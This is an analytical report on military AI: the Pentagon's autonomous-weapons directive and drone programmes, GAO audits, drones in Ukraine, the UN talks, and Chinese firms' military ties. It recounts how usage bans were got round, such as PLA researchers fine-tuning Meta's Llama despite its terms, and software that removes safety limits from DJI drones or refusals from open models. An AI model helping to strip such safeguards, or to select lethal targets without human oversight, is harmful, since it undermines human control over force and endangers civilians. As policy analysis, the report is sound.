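Israeli officers approved the targets that Lavender marked, however quickly, but an autonomous weapon would attack without human approval. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for such weapons, and OpenAI's limit on them depends partly on Pentagon policy.

That policy allows autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon is paying for large numbers of drones and for software that could let them fight with little supervision. A person still chooses the target for most of the drones it is known to have bought.

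### Degrees of autonomy

The table shows four ways of dividing the work between a person and a weapon, with a real weapon for each.

| Degree | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Flies the aircraft and fires its weapons from a distance | MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone |
| Approval of each strike | Picks a target, after which the weapon steers itself there | Switchblade 600, a small American drone that explodes on impact |
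| Supervised autonomy | Watches the weapon pick and attack targets, and can stop it | Phalanx, a gun that protects American warships from missiles |
| Full autonomy | Launches the weapon towards an area, where it finds and attacks targets alone | Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radar signals |

Autonomy is much easier in some settings than in others. An object flying at a warship at the speed of sound is almost certainly a missile, and a military radar emits a distinctive signal. It is far harder to tell from camera images whether a person is a combatant or a civilian, or whether a soldier is trying to surrender.

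A drone with a camera, a processor and an explosive charge already has most of the hardware it needs to choose its own targets. An army could therefore turn a weapon that needs approval for each strike into a fully autonomous one by updating its software, and nobody outside the army would see the difference.

People also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. For years the Congressional Research Service wrote that the United States had no lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. Yet Phalanx has been at sea since 1980 and fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes human-supervised ones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls this lack of agreement a critical gap and argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them.

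### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

Many people believe that American weapons must keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person approves every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, points out that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy and that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 version does not ban them either. It sets up a process for approving them:

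1. Officials decide whether the weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, so Switchblade would normally count as one.
2. They check whether the weapon is exempt from senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. Cyber weapons and mines fall outside the directive altogether.
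3. Three senior officials must approve any other autonomous weapon that uses lethal force before formal development begins. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The developers need a plan for testing and a preliminary legal review.
4. The developers test the weapon. According to the Department of Defense, it must show that it is reliable and effective "under realistic conditions".
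5. Senior officials review it again before the armed forces can field it. This time the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is now one of the three officials who approve development.

The directive's central requirement is that every weapon let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told a UN meeting in 2018 that the right level varies with the weapon, the target and the setting, and that judgment does not have to mean manual control. Suppose a commander knows that a valley holds only enemy tanks and sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds there within the next hour. On the American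 view, the commander may have exercised enough judgment without seeing any of the tanks. The weapon must keep to the area and time the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or request an operator's input.

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objects that "appropriate" is vague and says the Pentagon discloses little about how it uses its reviews and waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that if the weapons leave the country, the United States will lose exclusive control over them. Defenders of the wording can answer that no fixed level of control would suit both a gun with seconds to stop a missile and a drone with hours to search for a lorry. That is a good reason not to require approval for every shot, but a weaker one for giving officials no examples of too little judgment.

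In June 2026 President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The law firm thought the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, or how much a new text would change.

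Even a small change to the directive, such as exempting more weapons from review or describing human judgment more loosely, could matter. Congress has some oversight, because the defence secretary must tell its defence committees about any change within 30 days. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that senators were working on their own rules, but a committee's approval is only an early step towards a law.

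### Thousands of drones, and software to command them

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. She presented it as an answer to the size of China's armed forces. The Pentagon budgeted about $500 million a year for it, but had fielded only hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline. It then gave the work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

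The budget requests have grown much faster than the number of drones. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems of all kinds, including $9.4 billion for aircraft. For 2027 it requested about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone, compared with roughly $225 million the year before. Nearly all of the 2027 money depended on a separate spending bill, so the figure is a better guide to what the Pentagon hoped to do than to what it could afford. The requests also cover unarmed aircraft and boats.

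Another programme, Drone Dominance, buys small attack drones through a series of competitions. The plan was for 12 companies to supply 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each in the first round, and for five companies to supply 150,000 at about $2,300 each in the last. Soldiers fly the drones during the trials, so these are mainly remote-controlled weapons. But a buyer with hundreds of thousands of drones will soon run short of pilots, which is a strong reason to want software that lets one person command many drones.

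The Pentagon has been looking for that software since Replicator. In 2024 it chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to work on drones that operate in teams. In January 2026 it opened a $100 million contest for an "orchestrator", a program that would turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a swarm. Later stages of the contest were to include sharing information about targets and running a mission "from launch to termination".

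Bloomberg reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered the competition. OpenAI supported an entry by Applied Intuition, which makes software for driverless vehicles, but limited its own part to translating spoken commands. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons. Under the proposal, Claude would interpret a commander's orders and coordinate the drones but would not choose targets, and people would be able to watch the drones and stop them. The Pentagon did not select the proposal.

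Anthropic's entry was consistent with its stated limit, but it shows how narrow that limit was. If Claude had turned a commander's orders into flight plans while another company's program picked the targets, the whole system could still have been an autonomous weapon.

The same division of work explains why a frontier developer's refusal has little effect on the weapons themselves. A drone's onboard software usually needs to recognise a vehicle and steer towards it, which a small vision model on a cheap processor can do. Defence companies such as Anduril and Shield AI build these systems and have no objection to the work. A frontier model would be more useful for planning and for communicating with the commander, and the Pentagon had several willing suppliers for those tasks.

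The January 2026 AI strategy, which also required the "any lawful use" clause, added further projects. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* describes Swarm Forge, which pairs elite military units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for managing battles. The strategy also gave commanders a reason to take part, because exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems may have their funding adjusted.

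### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the armed forces' 12th combatant command, equal in rank to Central Command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up its own smaller command to work with the new combatant command.

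The planning team is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English archers defeated a larger French army. Owen West, a former marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, runs it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that West and his deputy sent out a timetable on 30 November:

- By 4 December 2026, they would tell the services to create career paths for robotics specialists.
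- By 31 December, they would discuss the command's proposed legal powers with Congress.
- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon would send President Trump its choice of commander.
- By 1 October 2027, the command would begin operating.

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo states that if no legislation passes, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Democrats take control of both houses in January, so the team may well need that alternative.

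The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. The word "autonomous" in its name also covers remotely piloted drones, and the command could run for years without owning a weapon that chooses its own targets. Still, autonomous warfare now has a four-star general with a staff and a budget to defend. Until now, drone programmes had to compete for money inside services that preferred ships, tanks and crewed aircraft.

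Some of the likely suppliers have an influence on the plans that companies declining military work lack. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and the former politician Newt Gingrich are leading a separate study for Hegseth called Project Meridian. Musk's company SpaceX entered the orchestrator contest, and Luckey founded Anduril.

### Are armed forces more cautious than companies?

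Soldiers have a good reason to insist on reliable weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The Patriots' operators could have overridden the system. The deaths made the armed forces warier of automation for years.

Newer systems still fail in tests. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a naval trial off California one drone boat stalled, and another hit it and jumped over its deck. The accident is an argument for testing, since the navy found the problem before a war. But in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees testing of major weapons to cut its staff from 94 to 46.

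The best recent evidence on how the Pentagon follows its own rules is *Artificial Intelligence*, a report that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published on 14 October 2026. It examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach rests on the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and six tenets a deputy secretary set out in a May 2021 memo. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

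GAO surveyed the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Pentagon officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, so the ten in the survey are less than 3% of the total, and GAO cautioned that the results do not represent the rest.

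NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describe the answers:

| Question about the project | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone monitor its outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
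| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Does guidance set up a body to oversee it? | Nine had one or had begun to create one |

NPR presents the six offices that identified risks as a cause for concern, but the four that identified none may be more worrying. Any system that recognises targets has risks, so those four may not have looked hard enough. Some of the projects were at an early stage, though, which could also explain why their officials did not yet know about monitoring.

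The tenets have little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a formal instruction. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The division responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and did not expect to fill the others during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but by 22 October it had done neither.

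Bot Mutiny cites two complaints from the survey. The Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified systems, and the Air Force found that suppliers would not reveal enough about their models' data and workings. Commercial secrecy can make military testing worse, because an officer cannot easily check a model's weaknesses if the company treats its training data as a trade secret.

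The ten components answered the survey between June and August 2025, several months before Hegseth's AI strategy, so the survey does not measure the strategy's effects. The strategy seems unlikely to have made the projects more cautious. GAO notes that the strategy "clarified" Responsible AI, which had meant testing and oversight, to cover Hegseth's demand for models without usage limits.

However, NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop standard methods for testing AI and, according to Crowell & Moring, also called for a dedicated test range.

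Some of what looks like military caution may only be bureaucratic delay. The Pentagon has long been slow to approve even defensive weapons against drones, and in November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance to speed up approvals, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Approval can be slow because of careful testing or because of paperwork, and reformers in a hurry may not distinguish between the two.

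The claim that armed forces are more cautious is probably true of failures that hurt their own side, since a drone that turns back towards its launcher will not stay in service for long. The claim is less convincing for mistakes about who is a civilian, because the victims do not work for the buyer and the army may never learn of the mistake. A company selling to the public hears about its model's mistakes from millions of users, though it often releases the model before fixing them.

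### What war has done to drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows that jamming can make an army less cautious about autonomy. Both sides depend on small drones that a pilot steers through a video link. The enemy jams the link, often in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to its target. Engineers responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot picks on the screen, so the drone can finish the attack after losing contact.

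In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time. Each hit then costs about $3,300. If a $100 guidance module raises the hit rate to 75%, each hit costs $800. An army short of money and pilots would find it very hard to turn that down, whatever it thought about autonomous weapons before the war.

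In 2025 the Pentagon gave Auterion, an American-German software company, a contract worth about $50 million to supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine. Ukraine planned to buy around 4.5 million small drones that year, so the kits would equip fewer than one in a hundred of them.

These drones are mostly semi-autonomous under the American directive, because a person still picks the target. Bondar found that full autonomy had not reached the battlefield, though some tasks, such as navigation and object recognition, were increasingly automatic. The software company Swarmer makes a program that allows more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Soldiers set a target area, and the drones coordinated with each other to determine which should strike and when.

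Ukraine's military intelligence agency says that a Russian drone, the V2U, can search for and choose targets by itself. This is plausible, because wreckage shows that it carries a camera and a powerful commercial processor. But the wreckage doesn't show how often Russian crews let the drone choose targets, or how well it did so, and Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to the threat. The V2U is good evidence that Russia is trying to build a fully autonomous drone, but weaker evidence that it has one that works.

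Both armies also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, sometimes for 20 kilometres or more. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot stays in control to the end. These drones are slower and carry less, and the cable can snag. But their popularity suggests that soldiers want a drone that gets through, and will have a person or a program steer it, whichever works better.

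The war has also changed what other countries consider normal. American officers and companies study it closely, and Project Agincourt's case for cheap weapons that defeat expensive ones draws heavily on it. If a war broke out with China, whose companies are developing armed robots of their own, American commanders would face the same jamming over much greater distances. They would also have an approved way to skip the directive's senior review, because the war would count as an urgent need.

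### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement and report to the treaty's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. The draft would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and set conditions on the rest, including limits on the targets, area and duration of an attack. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a good enough basis for negotiations.

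The main military powers have been less keen:

- The United States argues that the law of war already covers these weapons. In 2023 it preferred a voluntary declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries later joined. It supported UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024, but voted against one in November 2025.
- Russia also says existing law is enough, and has voted against the resolutions every year.
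- China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. It defines them so narrowly, however, that the ban would cover only weapons that nobody can switch off once they start and that kill indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon anyway.
- India, which has large armed forces and two nuclear-armed rivals, considers a binding treaty premature.

The vote in November 2025 was 156 to 5, but the experts and the review conference work by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Even a decision to start negotiating would not restrict any weapons. Governments would still have to agree on a text, and it would bind only the countries that joined.

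Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, without the military powers, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The United States largely stopped using landmines for many years, partly because many of its allies had given them up, but it later supplied both kinds of weapon to Ukraine.

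## Chinese companies and military use

Google's employees could protest against Maven in public, and Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court. Either would be much harder for a Chinese technology company or its employees. The company depends on officials for licences, subsidies and permission to sell shares, and the judges who would hear its case answer to the Communist Party. In March 2025 the government also restricted what people may publish about the armed forces. Austin Wang, a RAND researcher, told the sanctions research firm Kharon that a company could now break the law by disclosing how soldiers use its products.

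A company can still quietly avoid military work by not bidding for contracts. Some companies also insist that their products are for civilians only. The robot maker Unitree and the drone maker DJI publicly opposed the use of their machines in combat, but armies have used them anyway.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's strategy for drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state weapons makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence policy. Technology is now supposed to move mainly in the other direction, from civilian companies to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Officials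 have used the phrase less in public in recent years, but their aims seem unchanged.

Much of the strategy relies on rewards. The Decoder reports that subsidies and tax incentives encourage civilian companies to adapt their products for military use. A company that completes an advertised PLA contract may also get access to unadvertised ones, which often have better profit margins.

Tai Ming Cheung, who studies Chinese defence technology at the University of California San Diego, told Kharon that regulation, secrecy and the risk of foreign sanctions limited cooperation between Chinese companies and the military for years. He thinks Chinese leaders have since increased their support for it, partly in response to American export controls.

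### What the law requires

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep it secret. Anyone who obstructs that work risks up to 15 days' detention, or criminal charges in serious cases. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property and assign military production to companies once it has ordered a mobilisation.

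The American government can also compel production, under the Defense Production Act. China and the United States differ more in how a company can respond to such an order. Anthropic could have challenged one before judges who had the power to overrule the president.

Scholars disagree about how much Article 7 adds. In 2018 two lawyers from the Beijing firm Zhong Lun argued, in a declaration for the telecoms company Huawei, that Chinese law did not let the government order Huawei to plant spying tools in its equipment. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, disputed their reading the following year and added that legal limits would not stop the party from getting its way. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School reads the article more narrowly than many American politicians do, but he also thinks its wording matters little, because officials could pressure a company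 without it.

In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai complained that American officials treated military-civil fusion as something China had already achieved, when it was still an ambition. An article republished by ThreatBeat argues that China's army can benefit from civilian technology without an order or a company's consent. This seems right for anything sold openly. Compulsion would matter more for something only the company can provide, such as its engineers' time or an unreleased model.

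### Who sells AI to the army

The PLA seems to have plenty of willing suppliers for ordinary purchases. McFaul and colleagues at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, collected 2,857 notices announcing the winners of AI-related military contracts in 2023 and 2024. They counted 3,789 organisations that had bid at least once and 1,560 that had won. They then examined the 338 that had won two or more.

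| Kind of supplier | Number | Published value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

The state-owned companies, many of them traditional arms makers, received about 63% of the money. But companies reporting no state ownership won the most contracts, 764, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. Some may have hidden ties to the state, since CSET relied on what each company said about its owners.

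The purchases ranged from office-style software to weapons. iFlytek Digital, which has close links to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, won 20 contracts, including one to translate speech and one to help commanders make decisions. Sichuan Tengden, founded by a former fighter-aircraft designer, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone called the TB-001. This was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system. Tsinghua University won a contract for software that generates virtual targets for drones, and East China Normal University won one for software that helps unmanned vehicles navigate.

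These notices cover only a small part of Chinese military spending. The 2,090 that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. The PLA does not publish its classified contracts. A list of bidders also doesn't show how many companies chose not to bid, or whether they did so out of principle.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a later CSET study, examined more than 9,000 army requests for proposals from the same two years. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to recognise people by their walk, or to make and detect deepfakes. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. An army that buys this way loses little when a supplier drops out,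 because it can advertise the same small project again.

### DeepSeek in military tenders

The Hangzhou company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, a cheap open-weight model that could compete with leading American ones. Within weeks, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military support vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters reviewed PLA tenders from that year and found DeepSeek's models in a dozen and Alibaba's Qwen in only one (Taipei Times, 2025).

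Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battle scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. The claimed speed works out to less than five milliseconds per scenario, so an ordinary simulation program may have assessed most of them.

Other requests are for systems closer to combat use. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another request was for a DeepSeek model to help with psychological attacks and propaganda. All of these documents show what the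 army wanted to buy, and some of the systems may never have worked or been built.

An American State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. The tenders don't show whether the company agreed, because a contractor can download the model and build the product without DeepSeek's help. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* finds that private companies won most of the contracts for such tools. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds its computers mainly around Huawei chips.

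DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". A month later the company released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no such restriction, and it did the same with an updated V3 in March 2025. DeepSeek explained that developers found a standard licence easier to understand. It therefore seems to have dropped the ban for convenience, while the PLA was becoming interested.

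Most Chinese AI companies now publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). If DeepSeek restored its ban on military use, the army could keep using the versions it has and get its next model from Alibaba.

### Llama without permission

Chinese researchers had already adapted Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, for military use despite Meta's ban. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, describes a June 2024 paper by six researchers, some at institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They built ChatBIT, a military question-answering system, from the model and hoped to use it for intelligence analysis and later for planning and command decisions.

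The researchers needed little from anyone else. The version of Llama 2 they chose has 13 billion parameters, which take up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one good AI chip. They trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. A team can then run such a model on its own computers, so the original developer can't see the questions users ask or cut off access by closing an account.

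Meta's terms prohibited using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said any use by the PLA was unauthorised. But Meta had few ways to enforce its terms. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, contrasts this with the control developers keep over closed models. Meta could in theory have sued, but a Chinese court was very unlikely to order the PLA's main research academy to delete its software.

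ChatBIT may not have been very capable. According to the paper, it beat some models that were about 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but the paper did not explain how the researchers measured this. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean". Reuters could not establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. The project is much better evidence that the ban could not keep Llama out of military laboratories than that Llama strengthened the PLA.

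Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that American defence and national security agencies could use Llama, as could contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. The Deccan Herald describes this permission as an exception to Meta's usage policy. One contractor, Scale AI, was already adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses. The announcement named 14 partner companies and work that several had already begun, so Meta must have been preparing it before the news about ChatBIT came out.

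Meta later made the same exception for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Kaplan (2025) says in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and European Union institutions in September 2025. Digital Watch's *Meta offers Llama AI to US allies amid global tech race* notes that the terms still barred direct military and espionage uses.

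The original ban probably restrained American contractors more than the PLA, because the contractors' lawyers checked licence terms. Llama may also have kept reaching Chinese military laboratories through a DeepSeek model. McFaul and Bresnick found that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China, for research using "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. The name best fits a model that DeepSeek made by retraining Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from R1.

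### Unitree's pledge

Unitree sells robot dogs, some for less than $3,000. Boston Dynamics, its best-known American rival, charges about $75,000 for its own. In August 2022 Russian media showed a Unitree Go1 with a rocket launcher on its back. Unitree told the South China Morning Post that its robots were for civilian use only, and that it could not trace this one because resellers were involved.

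Two months later Unitree, Boston Dynamics and four other companies signed an open letter, which Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) prints in full. They promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or support anyone else in doing so, and to review customers' plans "when possible". They said they did not object to "existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) lists Unitree among the companies that had discussed the problem over the previous year.

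In May 2024 the PLA took robot dogs armed with automatic rifles to a joint exercise in Cambodia. Unitree's name was visible on one of them, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*. The Taipei Times (2024) reports that the dogs were remote-controlled and that, on the opening day, handlers showed only how they walked. A Chinese soldier told state television that such a robot could replace people in scouting and in striking targets. In April 2025 the PLA released a video of a Unitree Go2 firing a rifle at a target. That July two armed Unitree robots took part in military training at a college in Chongqing, where one of them launched a rocket across an athletics field. However, DW found that a widely shared video of Unitree's humanoid robots at a shooting exercise was AI-generated.

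Unitree says it does not sell to the Chinese military, and in August 2025 it blamed third parties for arming its robots. Nobody has shown how the army got the robots it used, but they are easy to buy, so the army could have got them without Unitree knowing. American marines armed a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher for a test in 2023, presumably without the company's permission.

The sales to universities are harder to reconcile with the pledge. Kharon found at least eight university customers that held licences for classified defence work. In December 2022, two months after Unitree signed the letter, one of them, North University of China, gave "weapon science and technology" as the purpose of its purchase. The university is known for its weapons research, so even a brief review of its plans should have raised concerns. Unitree did not reply to Kharon's questions about such sales.

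Unitree also owed a good deal to the state by then. In 2017, when the company was close to collapse, emergency funding "brought it back to life", according to a government document cited by Kharon. In February 2025 its founder, Wang Xingxing, was one of six entrepreneurs invited to speak at a meeting with Xi. A company in that position could probably turn down a military order quietly, but publicly complaining about the army's videos would be much riskier.

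### DJI's drones in Ukraine

DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones, and both sides were flying them within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Soldiers use them to find targets, correct artillery fire and drop grenades. In March Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, accused DJI of letting Russia use AeroScope, the company's system for locating its drones and their pilots. DJI denied helping Russia. It offered to block flights over Ukraine if the government asked, but this would have stopped both sides' drones.

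On 26 April 2022 DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company wanted to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat, and that the decision was about principles and did not favour either country. DJI went further than Unitree, because it gave up lawful sales in two markets.

The drones kept arriving through shops and traders in other countries. In 2023 Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, claimed that his country was buying about 60% of the world's supply of the Mavic, DJI's folding drone. Trade records reviewed by The New York Times showed that in the first half of that year Chinese companies shipped about $200,000 worth of drones directly to Ukraine, while Chinese trading companies sent at least $14.5 million worth to Russia. The trade figures include other brands, and Ukraine got many more drones through Europe. Russian programmers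 also distributed replacement software that removes DJI's flight restrictions, much as a user can remove the refusals from an open-weight model.

From September 2023, China's government required licences to export some drones and parts, and it banned exports of any civilian drone for military use. DJI said it would comply and repeated that it did not make or market products for combat. The rules gave Beijing some control over which army got supplies, a choice DJI had tried to avoid. They did not apply to sales inside China, and McFaul and Bresnick have seen procurement documents in which the PLA sought DJI drones.

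DJI's policy against military use has earned it little credit in Washington. The Pentagon put the company on a list of Chinese military companies in October 2022, and a federal judge upheld the listing in September 2025. The judge rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments but considered the policy irrelevant because DJI's technology had real military uses.

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree, Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, which then had 188 names (Stan, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies list*, 2026). Alibaba said there was "no basis" for its inclusion, and Baidu also denied being a military company (eWeek, *Pentagon Blacklist Hits China AI Giants Alibaba, Baidu, and Unitree*). Beijing called the list discriminatory (The National, *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations*, 2026).

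Fear of American sanctions used to be one of the better reasons for a Chinese company to avoid working with the PLA, but it is a weaker reason if the company expects Washington to list it anyway. The list gives Chinese companies almost no reward for avoiding military work. It still makes some sense as a way to keep the Pentagon from buying products that could strengthen a rival's arms industry, since a useful drone can do that whether or not its maker approves.

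### Caution inside the army

China's government has repeatedly promised to keep people in charge of weapons. In a 2021 position paper submitted to the UN, it called for human control over weapons that use AI. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises require China to give up little, since no nuclear power wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons is extremely narrow. In September 2024 China declined to endorse a non-binding plan for responsible military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul.

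Chinese military specialists' doubts are more convincing because the specialists are writing for one another. The Jamestown Foundation cites experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy who think R1 is too large for small unmanned vehicles. They warn that the smaller DeepSeek model they prefer for these vehicles sometimes gives unstable advice, including "over-aggressive target assignments". Other Chinese analysts worry about data leaks, enemy manipulation, and decisions that nobody can explain. Even supporters of DeepSeek want the army to test it thoroughly and keep people in charge of it.

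The Communist Party has its own reason to be careful with military AI. The PLA belongs to the party, and Mao's rule that the party commands the gun is still doctrine. A system that acts unpredictably, or that someone else can manipulate, threatens the party's control of the military even if it wins battles. Chinese leaders may therefore be slower than their engineers to let software start an attack.

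But wanting obedient AI is different from wanting restrained AI. Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Leaders who distrust their officers might rather have software that carries out Beijing's orders than a captain who uses his own judgement. People at the top would still be in control, but fewer people below them could object to an unlawful order.

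A war would also test whether the promises hold. The PLA is already seeking drones that can recognise and track targets with little human help. Over the Taiwan Strait, those drones would probably face the same kind of jamming that led Ukraine and Russia to add AI guidance to theirs.

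## Biological weapons: one state gave them up and another built them in secret

Outsiders cannot check whether China's army will keep its government's promises about AI, and the Soviet Union broke a similar promise about biological weapons. In 1969 the United States gave up these weapons, which spread disease with bacteria, viruses or toxins, and in 1972 it signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union also signed, just as it was starting to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

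Writers on AI governance often turn to biology because so much of it is dual-use. A laboratory that makes vaccines needs many of the same skills and machines as one that makes weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) uses the Biological Weapons Convention as one of five case studies for designing an international agreement on AI.

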